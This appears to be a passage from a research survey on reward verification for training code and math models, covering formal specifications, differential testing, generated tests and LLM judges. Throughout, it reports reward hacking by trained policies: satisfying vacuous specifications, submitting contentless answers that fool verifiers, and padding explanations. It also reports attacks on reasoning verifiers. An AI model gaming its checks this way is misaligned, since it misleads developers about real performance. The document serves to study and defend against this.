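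Policies do exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for specifications derived from contest problems. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan read the model's answers to five of these problems. In one, a packing problem, the specification required only a result of at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it, producing a program that is correct on every input without learning anything about how to solve the problem.

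Five problems are too few to show how much of the rise came from such shortcuts. To remove weak specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks from a broader benchmark and kept 1,149. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source remained. On the remaining tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The new tasks were also meant to be harder, so the lower reward does not measure earlier cheating alone.

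In these cases, the verifier works correctly. Returning 0 satisfies the specification but fails the task that the specification was meant to capture, so a stricter proof check would not prevent the exploit.

### Fixing the specification in advance

One response is to give the policy a fixed specification, as Ma and colleagues do. This prevents the policy from making the task easier, but it does not strengthen a specification that was already weak. In the packing problem, for example, Tan's model never had to alter the specification.

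Freezing therefore works only if the developer already has a good specification, and getting one usually takes a trusted reference. In *SWE-Proof*, a language model wrote the specifications with access to the human fix, the faulty code and the hidden tests. Automated checks required a model of the fixed code to pass verification and a model of the faulty code to fail it. Other language models then tried to write wrong programs that would pass. The proof does not cover three links: between the issue report and the specification, between the project's existing functions and the assumptions about them, and between the verified program and the actual patch. Tests and language-model audits support these links.

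A good specification is valuable when available. In *SWE-Proof*, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1% of issues on average across three verifiers when given the finished specifications, compared with 85.0% unaided. It resolved 88.2% when told only which functions and files to change, so most of the gain came from the rest of the specification. Some of that gain may reflect the hidden tests, which had helped shape the specifications.

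When Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6% of issues, no better than without them. In a separate test, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered too little of the required behaviour. A policy that writes its own specification can therefore produce a valid proof that its code meets the specification, even when the code doesn't do what the issue required.

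### Rewarding stronger specifications

The specification can't be frozen when the policy's task is to write it. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models finished Dafny programs and trained them to add specifications. When rewarded for passing the verifier, the models learned to leave out difficult clauses and write trivial ones. More of their specifications passed, but fewer were as strong as the reference specifications.

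Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. The Dafny verifier has to prove two statements:

1. Every input that the reference precondition allows, the new precondition allows too.
2. For those inputs, any output that satisfies the new postcondition also satisfies the reference postcondition.

Suppose the reference for the largest-number program requires a non-empty list and a result at least as large as every element. A new specification that also requires the result to be in the list passes both checks. "Ensures true" fails the second check because it allows an output of 0 even when the list contains a larger number, which the reference forbids. The added reward stopped the decline in quality, though a slightly smaller share of specifications verified.

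This method needs a reference specification for every program, and here Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references. The verifier had confirmed that the programs met them, but a program can also meet a vacuous specification. A policy that matches a weak reference gets full credit, so the reward doesn't encourage it to produce a stronger specification.

Huang and colleagues found an example in a program that reports whether a list contains a given name. The reference specification required that if the program answers "yes", the name is present. It placed no condition on "no", so a program that always answers "no" would meet it. The reference rejected two of eight wrong outputs in a test. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward wrote a specification that added a condition for the first item in the list, and this specification rejected five. It was already stronger than the reference, so the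 reward could not rise further.

Their own method, SpecRL, turns negative tests like VeriContest's into a reward. A language model suggests plausible outputs that the program does not produce. Half of the reward depends on the share of these that the specification rejects, and the other half on producing Dafny code that compiles and verifies. Verification is essential because "ensures false" would reject every output, right or wrong. In the name-search example, the SpecRL model wrote a complete specification that rejected all eight wrong outputs.

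Across 232 longer programs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way rejected only 24.3% of the wrong outputs, though this was more than the 17.6% for the Re:Form-style reward and the 18.2% before reinforcement learning. SpecRL doesn't need a trusted specification, but it treats the program as correct. If the program has a bug, the reward favours a specification that requires the buggy behaviour.

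### Comparing text, code and specification

A third approach uses no reference and checks whether the task description, the program and the specification agree. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) first uses Dafny to prove that the program and the specification are equivalent. This requires the usual proof that the program's output satisfies the specification, and a second proof that no other output does.

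A program that returns the larger of a and b meets the postcondition that the result is at least a. For the second proof, Dafny tries to prove that every value satisfying the postcondition equals the program's output. The proof fails because, with a = 3 and b = 5, the value 4 satisfies the postcondition but the program returns 5. This failure shows that the postcondition is incomplete.

This test can reject vacuous specifications without using a reference. It also rejects some good ones, because a task such as "return any position that contains x" has several correct outputs. Equivalence also doesn't show that the program or the specification matches the task. For example, a program that always returns 0 is exactly equivalent to a specification that requires 0. If the same policy writes both and misunderstands the task, both can contain the same error and pass.

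Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into ordinary language and have the user or another language model compare it with the original request. Claude 4 did the comparison in their experiments. This removes the need for a trusted reference, but the person or LLM making the final judgement can be wrong. Trusted references can also contain errors. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny collection, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

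*VeriEquivBench* only tests models, so its value as a training reward remains unproven. At the time, Claude 4 Sonnet solved none of its problems in four attempts, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given almost no signal. Partial credit might help, but someone would still have to judge whether the result matches the original request, which the equivalence proof doesn't check.

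## Judging code when no correct program is available

Most programming tasks come without a formal specification or a program known to be correct. A developer can still have a model write several programs for the same task, run them on the same input and compare the outputs. This is called differential testing, and software engineers use it to find bugs in compilers and database systems. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to code written by language models. If two programs print different outputs for an input that has only one right output, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

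Agreement is harder to interpret. As with reference programs, it is strong evidence of correctness only if the programs make independent errors, because programs that share a bug also agree.

Agreement among candidate programs is also evidence only about the behavior the checker compares. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. If every candidate sorts the original list and returns it, all the outputs are correct, and comparing them will not reveal that the candidates changed the original.

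### A slow program as the reference

A model can write its own reference program if speed doesn't matter. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, is usually much easier to get right than a fast algorithm. ALGO, a system from 2023, had a language model write such a program and checked faster candidates against its outputs on small inputs. The HARDTESTGEN paper describes a similar fallback for problems without human solutions.

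Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The brute-force program adds up every run. A list of 10 numbers has 55 runs, but a list of 100,000 has about 5 billion. A fast program goes through the list once, keeping a running total and the best total so far. A common bug is to start the best total at 0, so the program returns 0 for [−3, −1, −2] instead of −1. If the checker draws lists of three whole numbers between −5 and 5, about 9% of the lists contain only negative numbers, so 50 lists expose the bug more than 99% of the time. A random list of 100,000 numbers would practically never expose it.

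Small inputs cannot show that a candidate is too slow. The model can also misread the task when it writes the brute-force program. If that program mistakenly allows an empty run, it also returns 0 for [−3, −1, −2], and the checker rewards the buggy candidate.

The sample outputs in a problem statement can catch some incorrect reference programs. In *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a system for contest problems, a model-written reference program must reproduce all the samples before the system uses it. If the resulting tests fail later checks, the system tries another kind of reference program, such as a brute-force one. Solvita still learns from a contest judge's verdicts, and it learns only which strategies to choose, because the language model's parameters never change.

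### Counting programs and tests together

CodeT, a method from 2022, has a model write both programs and tests, any of which may be wrong. It then groups programs that pass exactly the same tests (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *ZeroCoder*). A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.

CodeT groups programs that pass the same tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by its number of tests. If six programs pass the same two tests and three others pass the same five, the groups score 12 and 15, so CodeT chooses a program from the second group. Counting programs alone would have favoured the first. Multiplying helps if wrong programs seldom pass many tests, but it fails if one misreading of the task produced both the three programs and the expected outputs in their five tests.

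In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of this kind of selection for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench. A single program was correct 26.0% of the time. Choosing among 32 programs with 32 generated tests raised this to 29.1%, about a third of the possible gain, since at least one of the 32 programs was correct on 35.9% of problems.

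### Comparing outputs on generated inputs

Models often get expected outputs wrong, so a third approach uses only test inputs. The checker runs every candidate on them and groups the candidates by their output. DiffCodeGen, by He, Wang and colleagues, finds inputs by fuzzing, in which it automatically alters inputs and keeps those that make a program run new parts of its code. It then divides the candidates into two clusters of programs that behave similarly and returns the most central program in the larger cluster. Because it fuzzes only one candidate, it may miss a special case that candidate has no code for. DiffCodeGen chooses an answer but does not train the model.

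Xu and colleagues use the same comparison as a reward for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the problems it has to solve without seeing their answers. For each problem, the model writes 10 inputs, and the system adds the example inputs from the problem statement. It then writes 16 programs. A program's score is the share of inputs on which it prints the most common output, and a crash on an input adds nothing to the score.

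In one problem, the 16 programs had to count the arrays that met certain conditions. On one input, seven programs printed 2, four printed 3, three printed 0 and two printed 1. The right answer was 2. Across all ten generated inputs, the seven correct programs scored 1.0 and the nine wrong ones scored less. The correct programs were a minority, but they scored highest because the wrong ones were split among different answers.

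In another problem, the programs had to compute 1 + N + N² + … + Nᴹ and print "inf" if the total exceeded one billion. All 16 programs agreed on every generated input, but two of them incorrectly printed 1,073,741,823 instead of "inf" for N = 2 and M = 29. The generated inputs included N = 2 with M = 20 and M = 30, but not M = 29. Since all the scores were equal, every advantage was zero, so training neither penalized nor reinforced the error.

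More than 91% of the programs that scored 0.5 or less failed the hidden tests. But among programs with a perfect score, 44.2% of Qwen3-4B's and 51.9% of Qwen3-8B's were also wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the score is better at identifying wrong programs than at confirming correct ones. Much of this difference arises because most of the programs were wrong to begin with. Only about 26% of Qwen3-4B's were correct. For that model, a perfect score multiplied the odds of being correct by about 3.6, and a score of 0.5 or less divided them by about 4, so the score was almost equally informative in both directions.

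Xu and colleagues' training method, ERPO, calculates the usual GRPO advantages, then sets them to zero for the higher-scoring half of each group. The policy therefore learns mainly to avoid programs that disagree with the others. A second term penalises the policy if its choice of words becomes too random. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
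|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| GRPO on the agreement score | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Penalties only, for scores below 0.5 | 25.7% | 39.4% |
| GRPO on public tests with true outputs | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| ERPO on the agreement score | 36.7% | 46.3% |

The gains held across three runs and transferred to three other sets of contest problems, where the average share solved in one attempt rose from 13.8% to 25.4%. Even with 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved only 40.1% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 51.9% for the trained one.

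Surprisingly, an agreement score helped more than true outputs did. Both models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the training may have restored some ability they already had. A run that masked and penalised programs at random would show how much of the gain depends on agreement, and replicating the result on a model outside the Qwen family would make it more convincing.

ERPO also only partly protects correct programs. Suppose nine of 16 programs share a bug, seven are correct, and the two groups disagree on every input. GRPO gives each wrong program an advantage of +0.88 and each correct one −1.13. ERPO cancels the advantages of eight wrong programs but still penalises all seven correct ones.

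### Training the coder and the tester together

Another possibility is to train the model to write better tests while it learns to write better programs. In Fan and colleagues' ZeroCoder, one model alternates between writing programs and writing tests, and the system runs every program against every test. A selection rule such as CodeT's then picks the group of programs most likely to be correct, and each program in that group receives a reward of 1.

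A test earns 1 if a program drawn from that group passes it. It can earn up to 1 more, a limit that rises to 1.5 late in training, for rejecting versions of that program with small errors inserted by a tool. Without this second part, a test that every program passes would earn the full reward.

The selection rule becomes less reliable as training changes the programs and tests. For example, a rule that favours programs that pass the most tests works only while the tests are good. Fan and colleagues therefore use 10 problems with known answers to readjust the rule during training. ZeroCoder improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code generation by 14.5% relative to its starting score when it used no labels, and by 21.6% when it used the 10 labelled problems.

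*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a system that needs no correct programs but, in its main setting, still uses trusted tests for every training problem. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes. CURE also uses these tests to classify programs as correct or incorrect when it scores the tests the model writes.

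Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass all the trusted tests. A generated test that accepts those 4 and rejects 9 of the 12 wrong programs gets a reward of 9. If it also rejects any of the 4 correct programs, it instead loses 1 for each of the 3 wrong programs it accepts, so its reward is −3. A test that every program passes gets a reward of 0.

This reward comes from a condition for when generated tests can identify correct programs. Let u be the share of generated tests that are correct, v the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and w the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. If a correct program passes exactly the correct tests, it will pass more tests than a wrong program, given enough of them, when

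u(1 − v) − (1 − u)w > 0

With u = 0.4, v = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the left side is 0.28 − 0.06 = 0.22, so the tests work even though most of them are incorrect. If the coder and the tester tend to misread problems in the same way, w may rise to 0.5. The left side is then 0.28 − 0.30 = −0.02, and adding more tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

Training with CURE on 4,500 problems raised the accuracy of 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models by an average of 5.3%. Wang and colleagues also trained another model using only the trained model's tests as the reward, and the results were competitive with those from trusted tests. This second stage needs no labels of its own, but the model that writes its tests was trained using trusted tests.

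### Do separately written programs fail separately?

All these methods work better if different programs make different mistakes. Long before language models, engineers cared about whether programs do, because some safety systems run several versions of a program and follow the majority, an approach called N-version programming.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each separately wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests, then ran on a million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed.

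Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmers had not copied from one another, but they had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

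Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents from several companies to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same set of inputs, even when different agents had written them in different languages.

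The most common shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but sometimes a smaller circle contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while a circle with a radius of 5 is enough. A program with this bug incorrectly outputs that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

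Ron and colleagues tried every possible set of three programs and found that voting still helped, with the average number of failures falling from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. However, a single bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average for one program would be about 173. Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one program makes, but sets of three whose members shared a bug still failed on up to 419 inputs.

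The rollouts in a GRPO group all come from the same model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with 12 models on 224 contest problems. It calculates how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement the vote actually achieved.

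| Programs in the vote | All from one model | From different models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

If three programs are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. With only 27% of that improvement, the vote is still wrong about 8% of the time. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are also the most important ones for a checker to catch.

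Part of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, and the study did not include the strongest available models. The figures may also overstate the danger for rewards that compare outputs, because they count programs as failing together even if they print different wrong answers, which would not form a false majority. But in Xu and colleagues' experiment, programs with perfect agreement scores had a high error rate, which shows that wrong outputs often coincide or that the generated inputs miss the errors.

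### Problems with a score but no known best answer

For some problems, a program can score a solution even when the best solution is unknown. For example, we may not know the shortest route through 1,000 cities, but a short program can check that a proposed route visits each city once and add up its length. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) train models on 12 problems of this kind from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. Each problem comes with an official scoring program and a generator of test cases.

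The policy writes 16 programs for a problem, and the system runs each on the same 10 hidden cases. Lin and colleagues found two difficulties with using the raw scores as rewards. If scores differ by thousands of points on one case and by tens on another, the first case determines almost the whole reward. Several near-copies of a mediocre program can also influence the update more than one excellent program, because each copy gets its own advantage.

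Their method, RiVER, therefore ranks the programs separately on each case. An invalid result earns −1 and the best program earns 1. With 16 programs, the other valid results earn

(15 − rank)/13 − 0.5

limited to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Second place earns 0.5 and ninth place about −0.04. The average over the 10 cases becomes the program's advantage. The correction for copies is only partial. Seven identical programs tied for second place each earn about 0.27, or 1.9 in total, which is still more than the winner's 1.

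If 15 programs use the same mediocre method and one finds a better solution, RiVER gives the highest reward to the exception, which an agreement reward such as a majority vote would penalise. RiVER can do this because the scoring program, written by the contest's organisers, scores solutions independently of the policy. The highest reward shows only that a program is better than the other 15, so it may still be poor.

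RiVER raised Qwen3-8B's rating on a separate set of such contests from 845 to 987, a score that would still place it behind about three quarters of human participants. The model also improved by an average of 2.4 points on three benchmarks of ordinary programming problems with exact answers, although it had not trained on any such problems. GLM-Z1-9B, a model from another family, gained 157 rating points and 3.5 points on the ordinary problems.

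Lin and colleagues argue that training on raw scores fails to produce this wider improvement. Their results support this for Qwen3-8B, which gained only about 0.2 points on the ordinary problems when GRPO used raw scores. GLM-Z1-9B, however, gained 1.9 points this way, more than half of what it gained with RiVER, so ranking the programs seems to help but is not always essential.

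## Language models as verifiers of answers

Developers often use a language model to check whether a sentence in a rollout means the same as the one in the answer key, because this can't be determined by running a program or measuring a route. The checker can be a separate model or the policy itself.

The name "LLM verifier" covers three tasks, which differ in how much information they bring from outside the policy.

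| Task | What the LLM verifier reads | Information from outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an answer to a reference | The problem, the reference and the final answer | The reference |
| Judging an answer without a reference | The problem and the response | What a separate verifier learned in its own training, or nothing if the policy judges itself |
| Judging the reasoning | The steps of the response | Human labels or formal rules for valid steps |

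Matching is the easiest of these because the verifier does not have to solve the problem. A model that cannot work out that an angle is π/4 may still recognise that 45° is the same angle.

### Why rules reject correct answers

The simplest way to match answers is to compare them character by character, which rejects 0.5 when the key has 1/2. A symbolic checker turns both answers into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, so it accepts 0.5. But it can parse only the notation that its programmers anticipated, and it usually does not use the question.

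*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based checker that marked a correct response of 45° wrong when the answer key had π/4. The two are equal only because the question asks for an angle. In another problem, the key had the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the checker rejected the same quantity written as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

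The table shows the share of a strong reasoning model's correct answers that three widely used checkers accepted. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample.

| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mostly string matching | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math, symbolic | 95% | 86% | 58% |
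| Hugging Face Math-Verify, symbolic | 95% | 88% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers that these checkers accepted were correct, so nearly all their errors are false negatives. These errors become more common as models improve, because stronger models solve harder problems, and the rules handle the answers to those problems badly.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, out of roughly a million responses to mathematics problems. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. If the checker accepted most of the other responses, it still recognised around 90% of all correct answers, much as in the table, because the 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers only. The checker most often rejected correct answers because they contained words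 or differed in formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

A checker's false negatives can remove solvable problems from training. In one training run, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems in a batch, while language models found none for only 35%. The false negatives therefore removed 15% of the problems from that step.

A policy can learn to avoid some false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite one policy that started putting its answers in the format its checker looked for, and another that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. But a policy has no access to the answer key, so it cannot reliably guess any unusual notation the key uses.

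### Asking a model only after the rules reject

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that takes the problem, the reference answer and the answer being checked, then outputs "True" or "False". They trained it on 159,000 labelled examples, including some that another model made by rewriting correct answers in different notation. TinyV runs only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer, because the checker's acceptances are almost always right. Running TinyV adds only 6% to the training time.

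Such a hybrid can accept correct answers that the rules rejected, but it can also accept wrong ones. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and the model accepts 60% of those. The false-negative rate falls by 6 percentage points, so J rises only if the model accepts fewer than 6% of wrong answers. Many models accept more. In a test on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.90.

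However, J can understate the benefit of a hybrid, because false negatives tend to cluster on particular problems. Accepting one correct answer that was wrongly rejected can make a whole group informative again.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems chosen because the rule-based checker had rejected correct answers to them. Adding TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check and were scored by a language model. The policy's score there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while its average on the other three benchmarks rose by 0.2 points. A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for mathematics gained 1.6 points on those three, all from one benchmark. The choice of training problems favoured TinyV, so the gain from training on a typical dataset would probably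 be smaller.

Huang and colleagues found somewhat broader gains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets, checking answers either with Math-Verify alone or with Math-Verify and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged the answers Math-Verify rejected. The table gives the best score from each run. Scores for the two mathematics datasets are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and scores for the general science dataset are from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

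| Verifier added to the rules | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| General reasoning model | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| general-verifier, trained by another team | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Verifier trained by Huang and colleagues | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The gain from general-verifier was largest in general science, where the rules miss the most correct answers. The general reasoning model was not trained as a verifier, and in a separate test, about a third of the answers it accepted after the rules had rejected them were wrong. It still helped, probably because most accepted answers had passed the rules, so at least 95% of all accepted answers were right. Using it increased training time by 25.7%.

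### Accuracy as a classifier and value as a reward

Surprisingly, the verifier in the last row of the table did worse as a reward than the general reasoning model, although Huang and colleagues had successfully trained it to be more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. In general science, using it as the reward left the policy slightly below its starting score.

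In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) present another verifier whose accuracy led to only small gains in training. They trained models of several sizes on 43,204 examples drawn from 15 language models' responses to 17 benchmarks. On mathematics questions, the 7-billion-parameter version judged 96.4% of responses correctly, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

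Most of xVerify's advantage comes from correcting false negatives, which are correct answers marked wrong. These errors mainly slow learning, and a policy can avoid some of them by changing how it formats its answers. Each wrong verdict distorts the score in an evaluation of a finished model, but it matters much less during training if the policy still gets enough correct rewards on similar problems.

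A verifier's accuracy matters when it is low. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for verifiers that have a reference answer, found that current verifiers, especially small ones, still have considerable difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that in its training result, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

These figures do not establish a general threshold, because accuracy depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 19% are correct, a judge that rejects everything is 81% accurate but has a J of 0 and provides no training signal. If half are correct, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, and the policy should improve under the theory of random errors. If the policy got worse instead, that would suggest that the judge's errors were systematic or that it became less accurate as the policy changed.

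### Answers with no content

Huang and colleagues' verifier failed because the policy learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier marked as correct. For about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the verifier's rewards agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses. Then the reward jumped while the true success rate fell steeply.

Other teams have seen the same outcome. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became one stock phrase that the judge accepted. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty responses.

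Applying the rules first doesn't protect against contentless answers, because an answer that fails the rules still goes to the model. Such answers are also easy to learn because the same one can work on every problem, whereas a correct answer usually works on only one.

Larger verifiers are not reliably harder to fool. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, responses with no content fooled the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Training may also fail to reveal that a verifier is vulnerable. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the general reasoning model that raised scores accepted more than a fifth of the answers in several types of attack, yet the policy never exploited it. They suggest that the policy was too weak to find the vulnerability. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same verifier.

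The best-supported defence against attacks is to have the verifier give its verdict immediately instead of writing out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues call verifiers that do this, such as xVerify, discriminative. When they attacked 16 verifiers, the main types of attack succeeded at most 1.1% of the time against the two xVerify models, but up to 77.9% of the time against models that reason first. They argue that an attack can steer the verifier's written reasoning and therefore its verdict. xVerify also had different training data, so giving the verdict immediately may not explain the whole difference.

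The 3-billion-parameter xVerify also worked well as the verifier during training. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o's verdicts, and the policy trained with it reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other runs on DeepScaleR.

Another defence is to find wrong answers that a judge accepts and train the judge to reject them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But a new search found wrong answers that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a developer would have to repeat the search as the policy improves. Combining judges may help less than their number suggests, since models make similar mistakes. One study found that nine leading judges carried about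 as much information as two independent ones.

### Judging an answer without a reference

Without a reference, the verifier has to decide whether an answer is right. This is practical when checking is much easier than solving, as in He and colleagues' experiment, where two small models judged their own solutions to Countdown puzzles.

The reward appears to have come from the model's own verdict, with a program that computes the true score used only to measure how often the verdicts were right. The paper is slightly unclear on this because one sentence mentions the program, but He and colleagues describe the verdict as the reward used in training, and they compare self-verification with a separate run trained on true scores.

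The experiment compared two judging prompts. Both asked the model to check that the expression used each permitted number exactly once and equalled the target. The second also told it not to solve the puzzle itself, and to immediately reject an answer that was missing or contained words. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model learned only with the second prompt. That prompt would block some answers with no content, but the two prompts differ in several ways, so the experiment does not show which instruction mattered. An instruction-tuned version of the model learned with either prompt, improving from above 60% to above 80%.

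Countdown is a favourable case because the judge needs to do only short arithmetic. DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's 2025 model, applies self-verification to mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, which no short program can check. DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs graded by human experts, then used the verifier's scores to reward a model for writing proofs. Self-verification on Countdown has no outside information like these expert grades. As the proof writer improved, DeepSeek used more computation to label new proofs that were hard to verify, and trained the verifier further on them.

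A fixed verifier is likely to fall behind the model being trained. In the study cited earlier, a verifier without references rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Its J against strong models could therefore be at most 0.17, and would be negative if it also rejected more than 17% of their correct responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. These figures come from separate comparisons, but a verifier with both weaknesses would have a J of −0.32 and would reward a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

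That study compared generators and did not train a policy. But a policy becomes a stronger generator during training, so a verifier that is adequate at the start may become harmful later, especially on hard problems.

### Judging the reasoning

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, especially on a multiple-choice question. A process reward model is meant to prevent this by scoring each step of a solution. Developers usually train it on steps that people or other models have labelled as valid or invalid. These labels come from outside the policy, but Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of those in PRM800K, a standard collection, are incorrect.

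Process reward models can also respond to how a step sounds instead of whether it is valid. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained against such a model lost 43% of its reward gain when the researchers rephrased its responses. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on scores from such a model fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on grade-school mathematics.

The second experiment avoided the collapse by using the process reward model only when every rollout in a group had a wrong final answer. In those groups, the model's scores can favour attempts that made more progress. In all other groups, the reward depends only on the answer key, so well-written but wrong reasoning cannot earn a higher reward than a correct answer.

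The damage done by a reward for reasoning is usually hard to measure because nobody can score the reasons exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can score them exactly. An access-control policy decides whether to allow a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination. The language model must give the decision and name the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

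They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with several rewards and scored its explanations with the exact program. The model scored 0.731 before this training.

| Reward | Reported by the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score for the reasons | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
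| Explanation cites the features that matter, with no penalty for extras | 0.974 | 0.692 |

When the reward covered only the decision, almost every rollout earned it, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The last two rewards could not detect padding, so the model learned to cite more features, including irrelevant ones. In one late explanation, it cited eight features when three were enough.

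Arunkumar and colleagues also tested an LLM judge, and the policy did about as well as it did with the exact reward. But the judge only had to report which features the explanation cited, and the exact program then decided whether those were the right features. The result shows that a language model can safely extract information from text, at least on this task, but not that it can judge whether reasoning is valid.

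*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits the checking between a program and a language model, for agents that use simulated phone apps. The program compares each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of required actions, and checks exact details, order and timing. The language model judges only flexible content, such as the wording of the message. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those accepted by the combined verifier were successful, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model alone. The reported figures imply that the language model alone accepted about a third of failed attempts, and the combined verifier fewer than 1%. Froger and colleagues used these attempts to test the verifiers, not to train an agent, so the results do not show whether a policy could exploit the remaining errors.

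### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

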